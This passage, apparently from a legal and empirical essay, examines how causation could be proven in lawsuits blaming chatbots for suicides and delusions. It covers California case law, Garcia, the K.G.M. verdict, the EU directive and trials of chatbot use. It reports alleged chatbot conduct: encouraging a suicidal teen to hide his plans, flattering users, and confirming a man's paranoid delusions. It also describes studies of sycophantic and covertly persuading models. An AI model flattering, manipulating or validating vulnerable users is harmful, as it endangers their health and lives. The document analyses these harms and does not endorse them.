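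Rutherford's concession is also less necessary when a log identifies each message and the company whose model wrote it. A plaintiff may still be unable to show which reply was decisive, because it is hard to know a person's mind even with the log. The asbestos instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, lets the plaintiff prove a contribution to the risk of cancer. It covers only asbestos cancers, so a chatbot plaintiff should expect the ordinary instruction, which requires a contribution to the harm itself.

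Asbestos plaintiffs have another advantage. Courts in toxic exposure cases distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused that harm in this person. Decades of research on exposed workers have settled that asbestos can cause mesothelioma and lung cancer, so the dispute is usually about specific causation. With chatbots, both questions are open. A log full of alarming replies is mainly evidence about specific causation, and a company may well respond that nobody has established how much such replies raise the risk of suicide.

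### Suicide as a superseding cause

A defendant whose conduct contributed to a death may escape liability if the law treats a later act as a superseding cause, one that ends the defendant's responsibility. Courts long treated suicide as a superseding cause almost automatically. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal replaced that approach with rules that depend on the defendant's intent and the dead person's state of mind.

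Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had harassed and humiliated him in front of friends, relatives and business associates until he became mentally disturbed and killed himself. The court rejected the defendants' argument that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. It traced the older cases to the time when English law punished suicide as a felony, and noted that suicide had never been a crime in California.

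Under Tate, a defendant who intentionally causes serious mental distress is liable for a suicide in which that distress was a substantial factor, even if the death was unforeseeable or the person could have resisted the impulse. Few chatbot plaintiffs are likely to prove this intent, because a company can design a product to hold people's attention without intending to distress them.

Negligence is the more likely claim, and its rule is stricter. A negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person could still have decided against it, the suicide is a superseding cause. The court did not think it decisive that the person "knew what he was doing". In *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co.* (1978), the California Court of Appeal likewise treated an uncontrollable impulse as a form of unsound mind,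 reading "insanity" broadly.

Months of messages could help either side on this point. A company could cite calm, practical messages in which the user weighed options or hid plans from parents as evidence of control. A family could reply that someone can plan carefully and still be unable to stop. They could cite Faber v. Board of Pension Commissioners, a pension case discussed in Tate, in which a man killed himself about nine years after an injury. He had ordinarily behaved rationally, but the court was concerned with his condition at the moment of the act. The delay did not rule out the injury as a cause.

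The court in Tate left open whether a voluntary suicide would still excuse a negligent defendant who could reasonably have foreseen it. California's general test for superseding causes gives plaintiffs an argument that it would not. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a third party's intervening act excuses the defendant only if neither the act nor its results were foreseeable. The Tate court thought the same rule might arguably apply to the act of the person who died.

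The defence is weaker still when the defendant had a duty to protect someone known to be vulnerable. Tate cites cases in which courts held hospitals liable for failing to guard patients at risk of harming themselves, even if the suicide was voluntary. Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide* (2026) describes a more recent example, Green v. Healthcare Services (2021). Jeffrey Green told staff at a voluntary drug treatment centre that he was not suicidal, but later wrote that he would be if he left. The Court of Appeal held that a centre that could reasonably foresee his suicide could not rely on it as a superseding cause.

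A family could argue that a chatbot company has similar warning when a user repeatedly discloses suicidal thoughts. The company's best answer may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a young man who had sought counselling from his church argued that its pastors should have referred him to professionals once suicide was foreseeable. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counsellors who were not therapists. It reserved the duty to prevent suicide for closer relationships, such as a hospital's with its patient, and worried that a broader duty would discourage people from offering help.

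Nally is less useful to a company accused of making things worse. Adam Raine's parents allege not only that ChatGPT failed to refer him to someone, but also that it urged him to hide signs of his plans. A court may also consider it important that a church was volunteering its time, while a company is selling a product. But a duty to avoid encouraging suicide is narrower than a duty to prevent it, and a plaintiff who relies on the narrower duty has to connect the death to the encouragement.

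When a user kills someone else, the intervening act is also a crime. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) applies California's substantial factor cases to that situation. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* quotes one decision that criminal conduct ordinarily supersedes earlier negligence, and another that this rule has lost its "dogmatic rigidity".

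Earlier illness also brings in the eggshell skull rule, named after the example of someone whose thin skull breaks under a blow that would only bruise another person. A defendant who wrongfully injures an unusually susceptible person must pay for the full injury, even if most people would have been unharmed. A company therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that millions of people used the same chatbot safely.

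The rule applies only after the plaintiff has shown that wrongful conduct caused some harm, so it cannot fill a gap in the evidence on causation. It also does not make the defendant pay for a condition the user already had. If the chatbot made existing depression worse, the damages cover only the worsening. The same medical history may support both the company's claim that the illness caused the death and the family's claim that the chatbot harmed an unusually vulnerable person.

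### The last instruction in Commonwealth v. Carter

Commonwealth v. Carter, a Massachusetts prosecution, involved a relationship conducted largely by text message and telephone. Conrad Roy was 18 when he died by suicide in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17 and had spent days urging him to carry out his plan and dismissing his doubts. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped. She told him by phone to resume, and she did not call for help.

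A judge sitting without a jury convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017. The judge treated Roy as responsible for his own actions until he broke off the attempt, but found that Carter then caused his death by instructing him to resume and failing to summon help. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court affirmed the conviction in 2019.

The conviction was based on that instruction, but the courts interpreted it in light of the earlier messages. Carter knew about Roy's fears and uncertainty because he had described them to her. When the Supreme Judicial Court allowed the prosecution to proceed in 2016, it described a campaign that had worn down his will, which helped explain why a few words on the telephone could be coercive. Similarly, in the invented example, the harmful reply adds nine points after a harmful history but only one after a safe history.

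Carter's lawyers argued that Roy had made his own choice, that her words were protected speech, and that the evidence of the call was weak. Nobody had recorded it, and the main evidence of what she said was a message she sent to a friend about two months later. The court rejected these arguments. A chatbot log may be much better evidence of the last words, although it does not show what the user was thinking when reading them.

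The decision only partly helps families. It supports finding that words caused a suicide despite the person's own part in it, even where the prosecution must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. But the trial judge did not treat the earlier pressure as enough by itself, and Roy's case had a clear turning point when he stopped his attempt and then resumed it. If a chatbot user never wavered on the last night, a court would have less reason to single out the final reply.

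Carter also concerned a human being who knew what she was urging. California similarly makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, as Tate notes. A civil claim against a company usually concerns what its employees should have known and done when they designed and tested the product, so the comparison with Carter's state of mind is loose.

### Garcia and claims about the whole product

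A design-defect claim treats the company's decisions about the product as the wrongful act, rather than a single reply. These include whether to verify ages, store memories or train the model to flatter. The replies are how the defect reached the user. The but-for comparison also changes: the court compares what happened with months of conversation with a safer product, rather than with the same history ending in a safe message.

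*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was an early ruling on such a claim. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that within a couple of months he became addicted to the app, withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, wrote to a chatbot playing a character from Game of Thrones, and died by suicide moments afterwards.

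The final messages show how much meaning can depend on earlier conversation. He asked the character what would happen if he came home right then, and it affectionately pleaded with him to do so. Someone who read only this exchange might have taken it for ordinary romantic role-play. But he had earlier told the character that the world he was in was cruel and that he would keep trying to get back to her. Garcia's lawyers could argue that "home" had acquired a particular meaning for him, while the company could argue that the last exchange gave the model no indication of what he intended.

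The court did not have to choose between those readings. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that courts do not treat ideas or words as products. The court allowed the product liability claims to proceed insofar as they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks or any way to exclude indecent content. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

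The court found that the company lacked the custody or control over Sewell that would create a special duty to prevent suicide. It still accepted that the company owed a duty in negligence, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. The failure-to-warn claim also survived, since his mother alleged that she would have stopped him from using the app had she known of its dangers. The court dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

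On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so these rulings allowed Garcia to try to prove her case but did not establish that the app caused her son's death. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider causation. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers worked on the case, Garcia argued in her complaint that the suicide was the predictable result of months of manipulation. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman cautioned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope".

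Design claims also face a more basic objection. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* points out that almost everything an AI system does reflects some design decision, including decisions about its training, instructions and memory. If any such decision can support a design claim, the distinction between a defective product and objectionable speech could disappear. This objection has force, but a plaintiff can partly meet it by naming a specific feature, describing a workable alternative and showing that the alternative would probably have prevented the harm. A general claim that the chatbot should have been safer is not enough, because it identifies no alternative to test.

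A court can also find a design too remote from the injury to support liability. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a family sued over a crash caused by a driver who was using FaceTime, alleging that Apple should have built in a way to lock drivers out. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal. A chatbot company might cite that case, but a companion chatbot, unlike FaceTime, may have exchanged messages with the user about the harm before it happened.

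### What the Los Angeles jury decided

In March 2026, a California jury considered a design claim in a trial about social media, not chatbots. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since early childhood. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists the features she blamed, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. She alleged that these features caused her compulsive use, which led to anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia.

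K.G.M.'s lawyers had to separate these features from the videos and posts she watched, because a federal statute, Section 230, generally shields platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. In a pretrial ruling, *Christina Arlington Smith vs TikTok Inc* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed Meta to argue that content had caused the injuries, but found that K.G.M. had enough evidence about the features to put the question to a jury. Pearl Cohen's *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* quotes Kuhl as noting that courts had rejected a but-for test for immunity, under which a platform would be immune whenever the harm would not have occurred without somebody else's content.

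Judge Kuhl also considered general causation. According to the *JCCP Sargon Ruling* (2025), the companies objected that the plaintiffs' experts relied on the effects of content for which platforms could not be liable. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that she found many of the underlying studies correlational but let most of the experts testify. Chatbot plaintiffs will face a similar difficulty if their experts can show only that distressed people use chatbots heavily.

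*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the jury instructions. Jurors could not hold a company liable for allowing or recommending third-party content, but they could hold it liable for harm caused by a feature of its platform if the company had negligently designed or operated the platform and that negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm.

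The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) had separate questions on whether Meta's negligent design or operation of Instagram was a substantial factor in causing harm and whether its failure to warn was. The jury answered yes to both. On the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), it also found YouTube's negligence a substantial factor. MLex reported, citing the plaintiff's lawyers, that the jurors had split ten to two, which is enough for a civil verdict in California.

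Meta and YouTube disputed causation throughout the case. According to LexBlog, they argued that no warning would have changed K.G.M.'s behaviour. After the verdict, Meta again argued that her addiction came from other people's content, according to Hollingsworth LLP. Critics also pointed to her life outside the apps. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, quoted by Calvert, noted that she had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child. The plaintiff's legal answer, according to an attorney analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026), is that a negligent company can be liable without being the only cause.

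The verdict shows that jurors can find a design to be a substantial factor in harm that developed over years, without identifying one decisive video or evening. It is less informative about how much the design contributed, because jurors answered only yes or no on the form. Its legal standing is also unsettled. The judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), but both companies had appealed by mid-July (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

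On social media, users write the posts and the platform builds features such as autoplay, but a chatbot company's own model generates the replies. Section 230 covers other people's content, so a chatbot company may find it harder to invoke, which could help plaintiffs. That removes one reason to separate the words from the design, but companies can still argue that the words are protected speech, and an appeal court may yet narrow the theory behind the Los Angeles verdict.

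### Dividing fault

A jury that finds several substantial factors may still have to divide responsibility among the people and companies at fault. The Los Angeles jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported that Meta's share was 70% and YouTube's was 30%. Shares can be much smaller. In an asbestos case before the California Court of Appeal (2015), the jury had assigned 5% of the fault to one supplier and 3% to another.

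Jurors can base these percentages on how badly each party behaved as well as how much it contributed, so the percentages do not measure causal effect. A careless company might receive a larger share than a careful one whose product had the same effect. In California, the percentages also affect how much each defendant in a negligence case pays. A defendant generally owes only its own share of non-economic damages, such as the loss of a child's companionship, but may have to pay all the economic losses.

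Even when a single company is responsible for the whole conversation, a jury may have to divide fault between the company and the user. The R Street Institute argues that courts must take user conduct into account, and OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT could be a basis for doing so. Tate limits this argument where the defendant's negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse, because the court thought it anomalous to blame someone for an involuntary act that the defendant had brought about. A jury might also assign a share of fault to parents, doctors or another chatbot company if a defendant proved that they were at fault.

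### The European presumptions

The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, changes how a claimant can prove such a case. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, which largely avoids the dispute in the California cases over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Compensable damage includes death and medically recognized harm to psychological health.

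The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. In a chatbot case, this might include internal safety tests or the instructions the model was given at the time. The court must protect trade secrets, and the company can also seek evidence from the claimant. If the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

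A court can presume causation in two situations. The first is when the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Lawyers will probably argue over whether suicide is typically consistent with a defect such as excessive validation, which makes general causation an issue again. The second is when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant, despite disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes whichever the claimant could not fully prove.

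The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It could do so with evidence that the user had made a firm decision before the relevant conversations, which could also defeat causation in California. National courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage, but a third party's contribution does not reduce what the company owes the claimant.

The start date could cause disputes in cases about long relationships. Older national rules still govern products already on the market by 9 December, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, counts as a new release under the directive. If a user begins confiding in a chatbot in November 2026 and comes to harm the following spring, the parties may have to establish which version produced the harmful replies before the court can decide whether the presumptions apply.

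## What trials show about weeks of repeated chatbot use

A family that blames months of conversation needs evidence that repeated use can change people in ways that one conversation does not. This question is part of general causation. The best evidence on it comes from trials in which researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none. Random assignment makes the groups roughly similar in illness, loneliness and everything else that people bring with them, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between the groups. The trials so far have lasted between five days and eight weeks.

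### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They studied how people respond to "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, claims to have feelings, and signs of personal interest in the user.

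To vary this behaviour in measured amounts, they used a steering vector. Inside a language model, text takes the form of long lists of numbers, which the model transforms layer by layer. The researchers trained an extra list, v, that made the model's replies more relationship-seeking when they added it at one layer and less so when they subtracted it. If h stands for the original numbers, the next layer received

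h + λv

where λ is the dose. Each participant talked to a version with one of five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely warm). Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of those. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. A strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

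The chatbot's sycophancy increased along with its warmth. On the researchers' tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like a chatbot at a dose of about 0.3. Lawyers who borrow the idea of a dose from asbestos cases should therefore be careful, because people did not become most attached to the most intimate chatbot.

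Over the weeks, the chatbot's appeal fell while people's attachment to it grew. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions steered away from relationship-seeking. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. The researchers compare this to a pattern in addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

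The timing makes that comparison less convincing. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot. The approaching loss may well have made their answers sadder, whatever the effect of the earlier weeks. A steady rise over all four weeks would have been stronger evidence of a cumulative effect.

To test whether repetition mattered, Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again after a month without further contact. Compared with a relationship-avoiding chatbot, a month of conversations with a relationship-seeking one raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points. Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Beliefs about whether AI is really conscious followed the same pattern,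 with a difference of 4.9 points after the month of use and 0.9 after one session.

These comparisons are the most direct evidence that repeated use has effects that a single exposure does not, but they have two weaknesses. Researchers randomized which chatbot people received within each study, but not which study they joined. The daily users also answered immediately after their last conversation, while the others answered a month after theirs, so recency could explain part of the difference.

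Another measure, whether participants said goodbye to the chatbot, avoids the problem of timing. At the end of their conversations, participants in both studies learned that the chatbot's servers would shut down, and could spend extra time saying goodbye or leave at once. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. The meaning of a goodbye is less clear, because some people are polite to machines and even the coldest version of the chatbot received many goodbyes.

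Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that, over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder about the end of each week's conversations. They describe this pattern as a signal of dependency. They estimate that emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.70, this implies risks of about 27% and 18%, or a relative risk of 1.5. If the emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot never prevented the pattern, the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/1.5, or about a third, so most participants who showed the pattern after them might have shown it anyway. The pattern is also far from a clinical diagnosis, because it is based only on whether two sets of ratings rose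 or fell.

After a month, the warmer chatbots had no discernible effect on mental health, good or bad. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so Kirk and colleagues suggested that they had missed a benefit rather than been directly harmed.

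### Loneliness and contact with other people

Both sides in Raine could cite the trials in their dispute over whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's isolation.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

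The most alarming result is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned a duration, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Loneliness may therefore have led to longer conversations, as well as the reverse. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but this doesn't account for someone who lost a friend in the second week and then began talking more.

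The differences between the assigned groups were small and mixed. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

Even these results are hard to interpret as simple effects of the assignment, because the main analysis held daily time fixed. The expressive voice led people to talk for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for typing. If longer conversations do harm, holding time fixed leaves out part of the voice's effect, just as controlling for the final reply leaves out part of the effect of a harmful history. When Fang and colleagues allowed for this, they found that the advantages of voice faded at high levels of use.

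Across all the groups, both loneliness and socializing fell a little over the month. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games as a control. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company after one week and after two, but not at the end. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

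Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it after the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game players. This is evidence against the idea that most people who try a companion app get hooked on it.

Guingrich and Graziano then asked why some users reported larger effects on their social lives than others. People who wanted more connection at the start were more likely to anthropomorphize Replika, crediting it with human qualities such as consciousness and feelings. Those who anthropomorphized it more also reported a larger effect on their relationships. In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting connection and reporting an effect.

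This part of the study is correlational because it did not assign people to want company or to see a mind in the chatbot. People who anthropomorphized the chatbot more also tended to report more favourable effects, and a separate scale of social health showed no link. If a user treats the chatbot as a conscious friend in their messages, an evaluator has some reason to think the conversations mattered to the user, but not to assume they did harm.

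Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to the sycophancy claims in the lawsuits, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to no chatbot or to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. Participants in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

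The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then held steady, so repeated use seems to have maintained it more than increased it.

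For a design-defect claim, this comparison has an advantage over one with no chatbot because it changes one feature and shows what a workable alternative would have done. However, the measured harm is slight and much less serious than the injuries in the lawsuits.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 306 people who already used AI gave it up for 14 days and another 319 gave it up for one. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, and social interaction increased. This experiment comes closer than the other trials to testing how users would have fared without a chatbot. However, participants stopped using AI for work and entertainment as well as for company, and people who know they are abstaining may make a special effort to see friends.

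Some findings favour chatbots. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which a companion chatbot relieved loneliness over a week, and did so more than journaling or watching YouTube. In a six-week study, students with a wellness-oriented companion app reported better well-being than students without it. In another trial in the review, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A chatbot may therefore help someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone, but help less than calling a friend would have.

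### Change in the user without stored memory

Researchers can separate changes in the person from the effects of stored text by erasing the chatbot's history after every session.

Ibrahim and colleagues did this, and participants in the sycophantic group still felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested memory directly. In that study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered nothing, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire. Users of all three felt closer to the chatbot over the sessions and became more willing to take its advice. Memory made no detectable difference to how close they felt. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people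 to chatbots with or without memory and found mostly null effects, although users of the version with memory saw it as slightly more of a friend.

These results weaken an argument a company might make, that early conversations stopped mattering once they dropped out of the model's context. They also give little support to the claim that memory fosters dependence, at least over periods this short. But results from a few days of summaries are weak evidence about the effects of seven months of stored confidences. Akbulut and colleagues also saw one possible effect of memory in users' messages. The rate at which users disclosed personal information grew faster with the version with memory, though those users did not report disclosing more.

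The results also include weak evidence of harm to human relationships. After five days, users of the version without memory and the version with summaries said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Users of the version with a questionnaire profile showed no such drop, and the researchers can only speculate about why.

Growth from session to session is weaker evidence than a difference between assigned groups. Akbulut and colleagues did not assign some people to one session and others to five, and the topic changed each day, so some of the growth may have come from the topics or from familiarity with the questions. The trials' results also conflict. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, users' feeling that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

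### How long a changed belief lasts

In the psychosis suits, the alleged injury includes false beliefs that grew over months. Researchers have studied belief change mainly through persuasion experiments, in which people state a view, talk to a chatbot instructed to change it, and state their view again. In an influential early study from 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later.

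In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. They contacted the participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 answered. Among these, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a related experiment, the AI had persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

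About a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes therefore survived. This may differ from the conspiracy result because the subject was different or the wait was longer. Either way, one persuasive conversation in January could still have some influence in the autumn, but probably much less than on the day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or compound it.

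Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated persuasion directly. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks without any persuasion, to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users kept an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

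Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the one open conversation, which moved them by 0.36. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the quiet effect was growing. The assistant argued its case more than twice as often to users whose habits gave it more opportunities to raise the subject, but their opinions moved no further than those of other users.

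The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and such effects fade. The quiet treatment also exposed people to little of the argument. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of that group's conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the argument. When it came up, the sentences that mentioned it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

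A companion chatbot's influence on someone in despair could be quite different. The user may raise the subject every night, which gives the chatbot regular opportunities to influence them. A sycophantic chatbot also agrees with what the user already believes, while the chatbots in these experiments argued against it. Still, the results of Velez and colleagues are a reason not to use the length of a relationship as a measure of exposure. Eight weeks of use contained very little persuasion, and an eight-month log could contain a great deal or almost none.

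In their data, more recent conversations also appear to have a larger effect. The estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among users who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week of it. Users' own behaviour determined which group they fell into, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Better evidence on repeated persuasion may come from *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations with 770 Italian adults over four waves. Kirk and colleagues also included weekly persuasion tasks in their trial, but left the results for a separate paper.

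### From a few minutes a day to months of use

Participants in these trials talked to chatbots much less than the people in the lawsuits did. Over the month, daily conversations totaled at most three hours and twenty minutes per person in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and averaged about two and a half hours in Fang and colleagues' trial. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a collection of 185 reports, the median length of use, where known, was 12 months. In 42 of the reports, the person had used a chatbot for most of their waking hours, or in repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight.

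Nobody knows how to extrapolate from the short trials to a year of use. Attachment might keep growing, or it might fade as the novelty wears off. Researchers also pay participants to keep talking, whereas ordinary users can stop when they lose interest. People who still confide in a chatbot after a year are therefore likely to be those it suited or kept engaged unusually well, and a trial's average may describe them poorly.

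The participants also differed from many of the people in the lawsuits. Kirk and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano all recruited adults, while Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer were teenagers. None of the three trials set out to recruit people in crisis. Guingrich and Graziano compared their 31 more vulnerable Replika users with the other 47, using measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health conditions. The more vulnerable users did not report greater effects on their social lives, but 31 people are too few to rule out a difference.

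Ethical precautions make the trials safer than ordinary use. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. Guingrich and Graziano asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive. Any responsible researcher would take such precautions, but they remove from the trials some of the conduct that the lawsuits describe.

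A plaintiff's expert can fairly cite this research to show that weeks of use can increase users' attachment to a chatbot and make them want more AI companionship, and that a chatbot's sycophancy can make human company slightly less satisfying. Attributing a suicide or a psychotic episode to a chatbot requires other evidence, because none of these trials measured either outcome.

A company's expert can cite the null results against a claim that ordinary use damages most people's mental health, but they are much weaker evidence against rare harm. Suppose a month with a warm chatbot made 1% of users worse by two standard deviations, a severe decline, and left everyone else unchanged. The average would change by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the confidence interval that Kirk and colleagues reported for emotional health.

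Counting crises directly would not help much at this scale. If researchers follow n people and see no crises, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 2,000 people that is 0.15%, so a trial of that size could finish with no crises even if the product caused crises in 1,500 of every million users.

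## Obtaining a complete record

Trials measure chatbots' effects on groups of people, so an analyst needs a person's own record to decide what happened to that person. When the user has died, the family usually starts with whatever it can find on a phone or laptop, but the company holds the fullest copy.

### The missing conversations in the Soelberg cases

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court on 29 December. Both allege that over months of conversation GPT-4o confirmed his belief that people around him, including his mother, were plotting against him. *OpenAI, Microsoft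 face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits.

The bank's lawyers relied on conversations that Soelberg posted online, including several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his chats. They allege that OpenAI declined to provide the full history. TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement.

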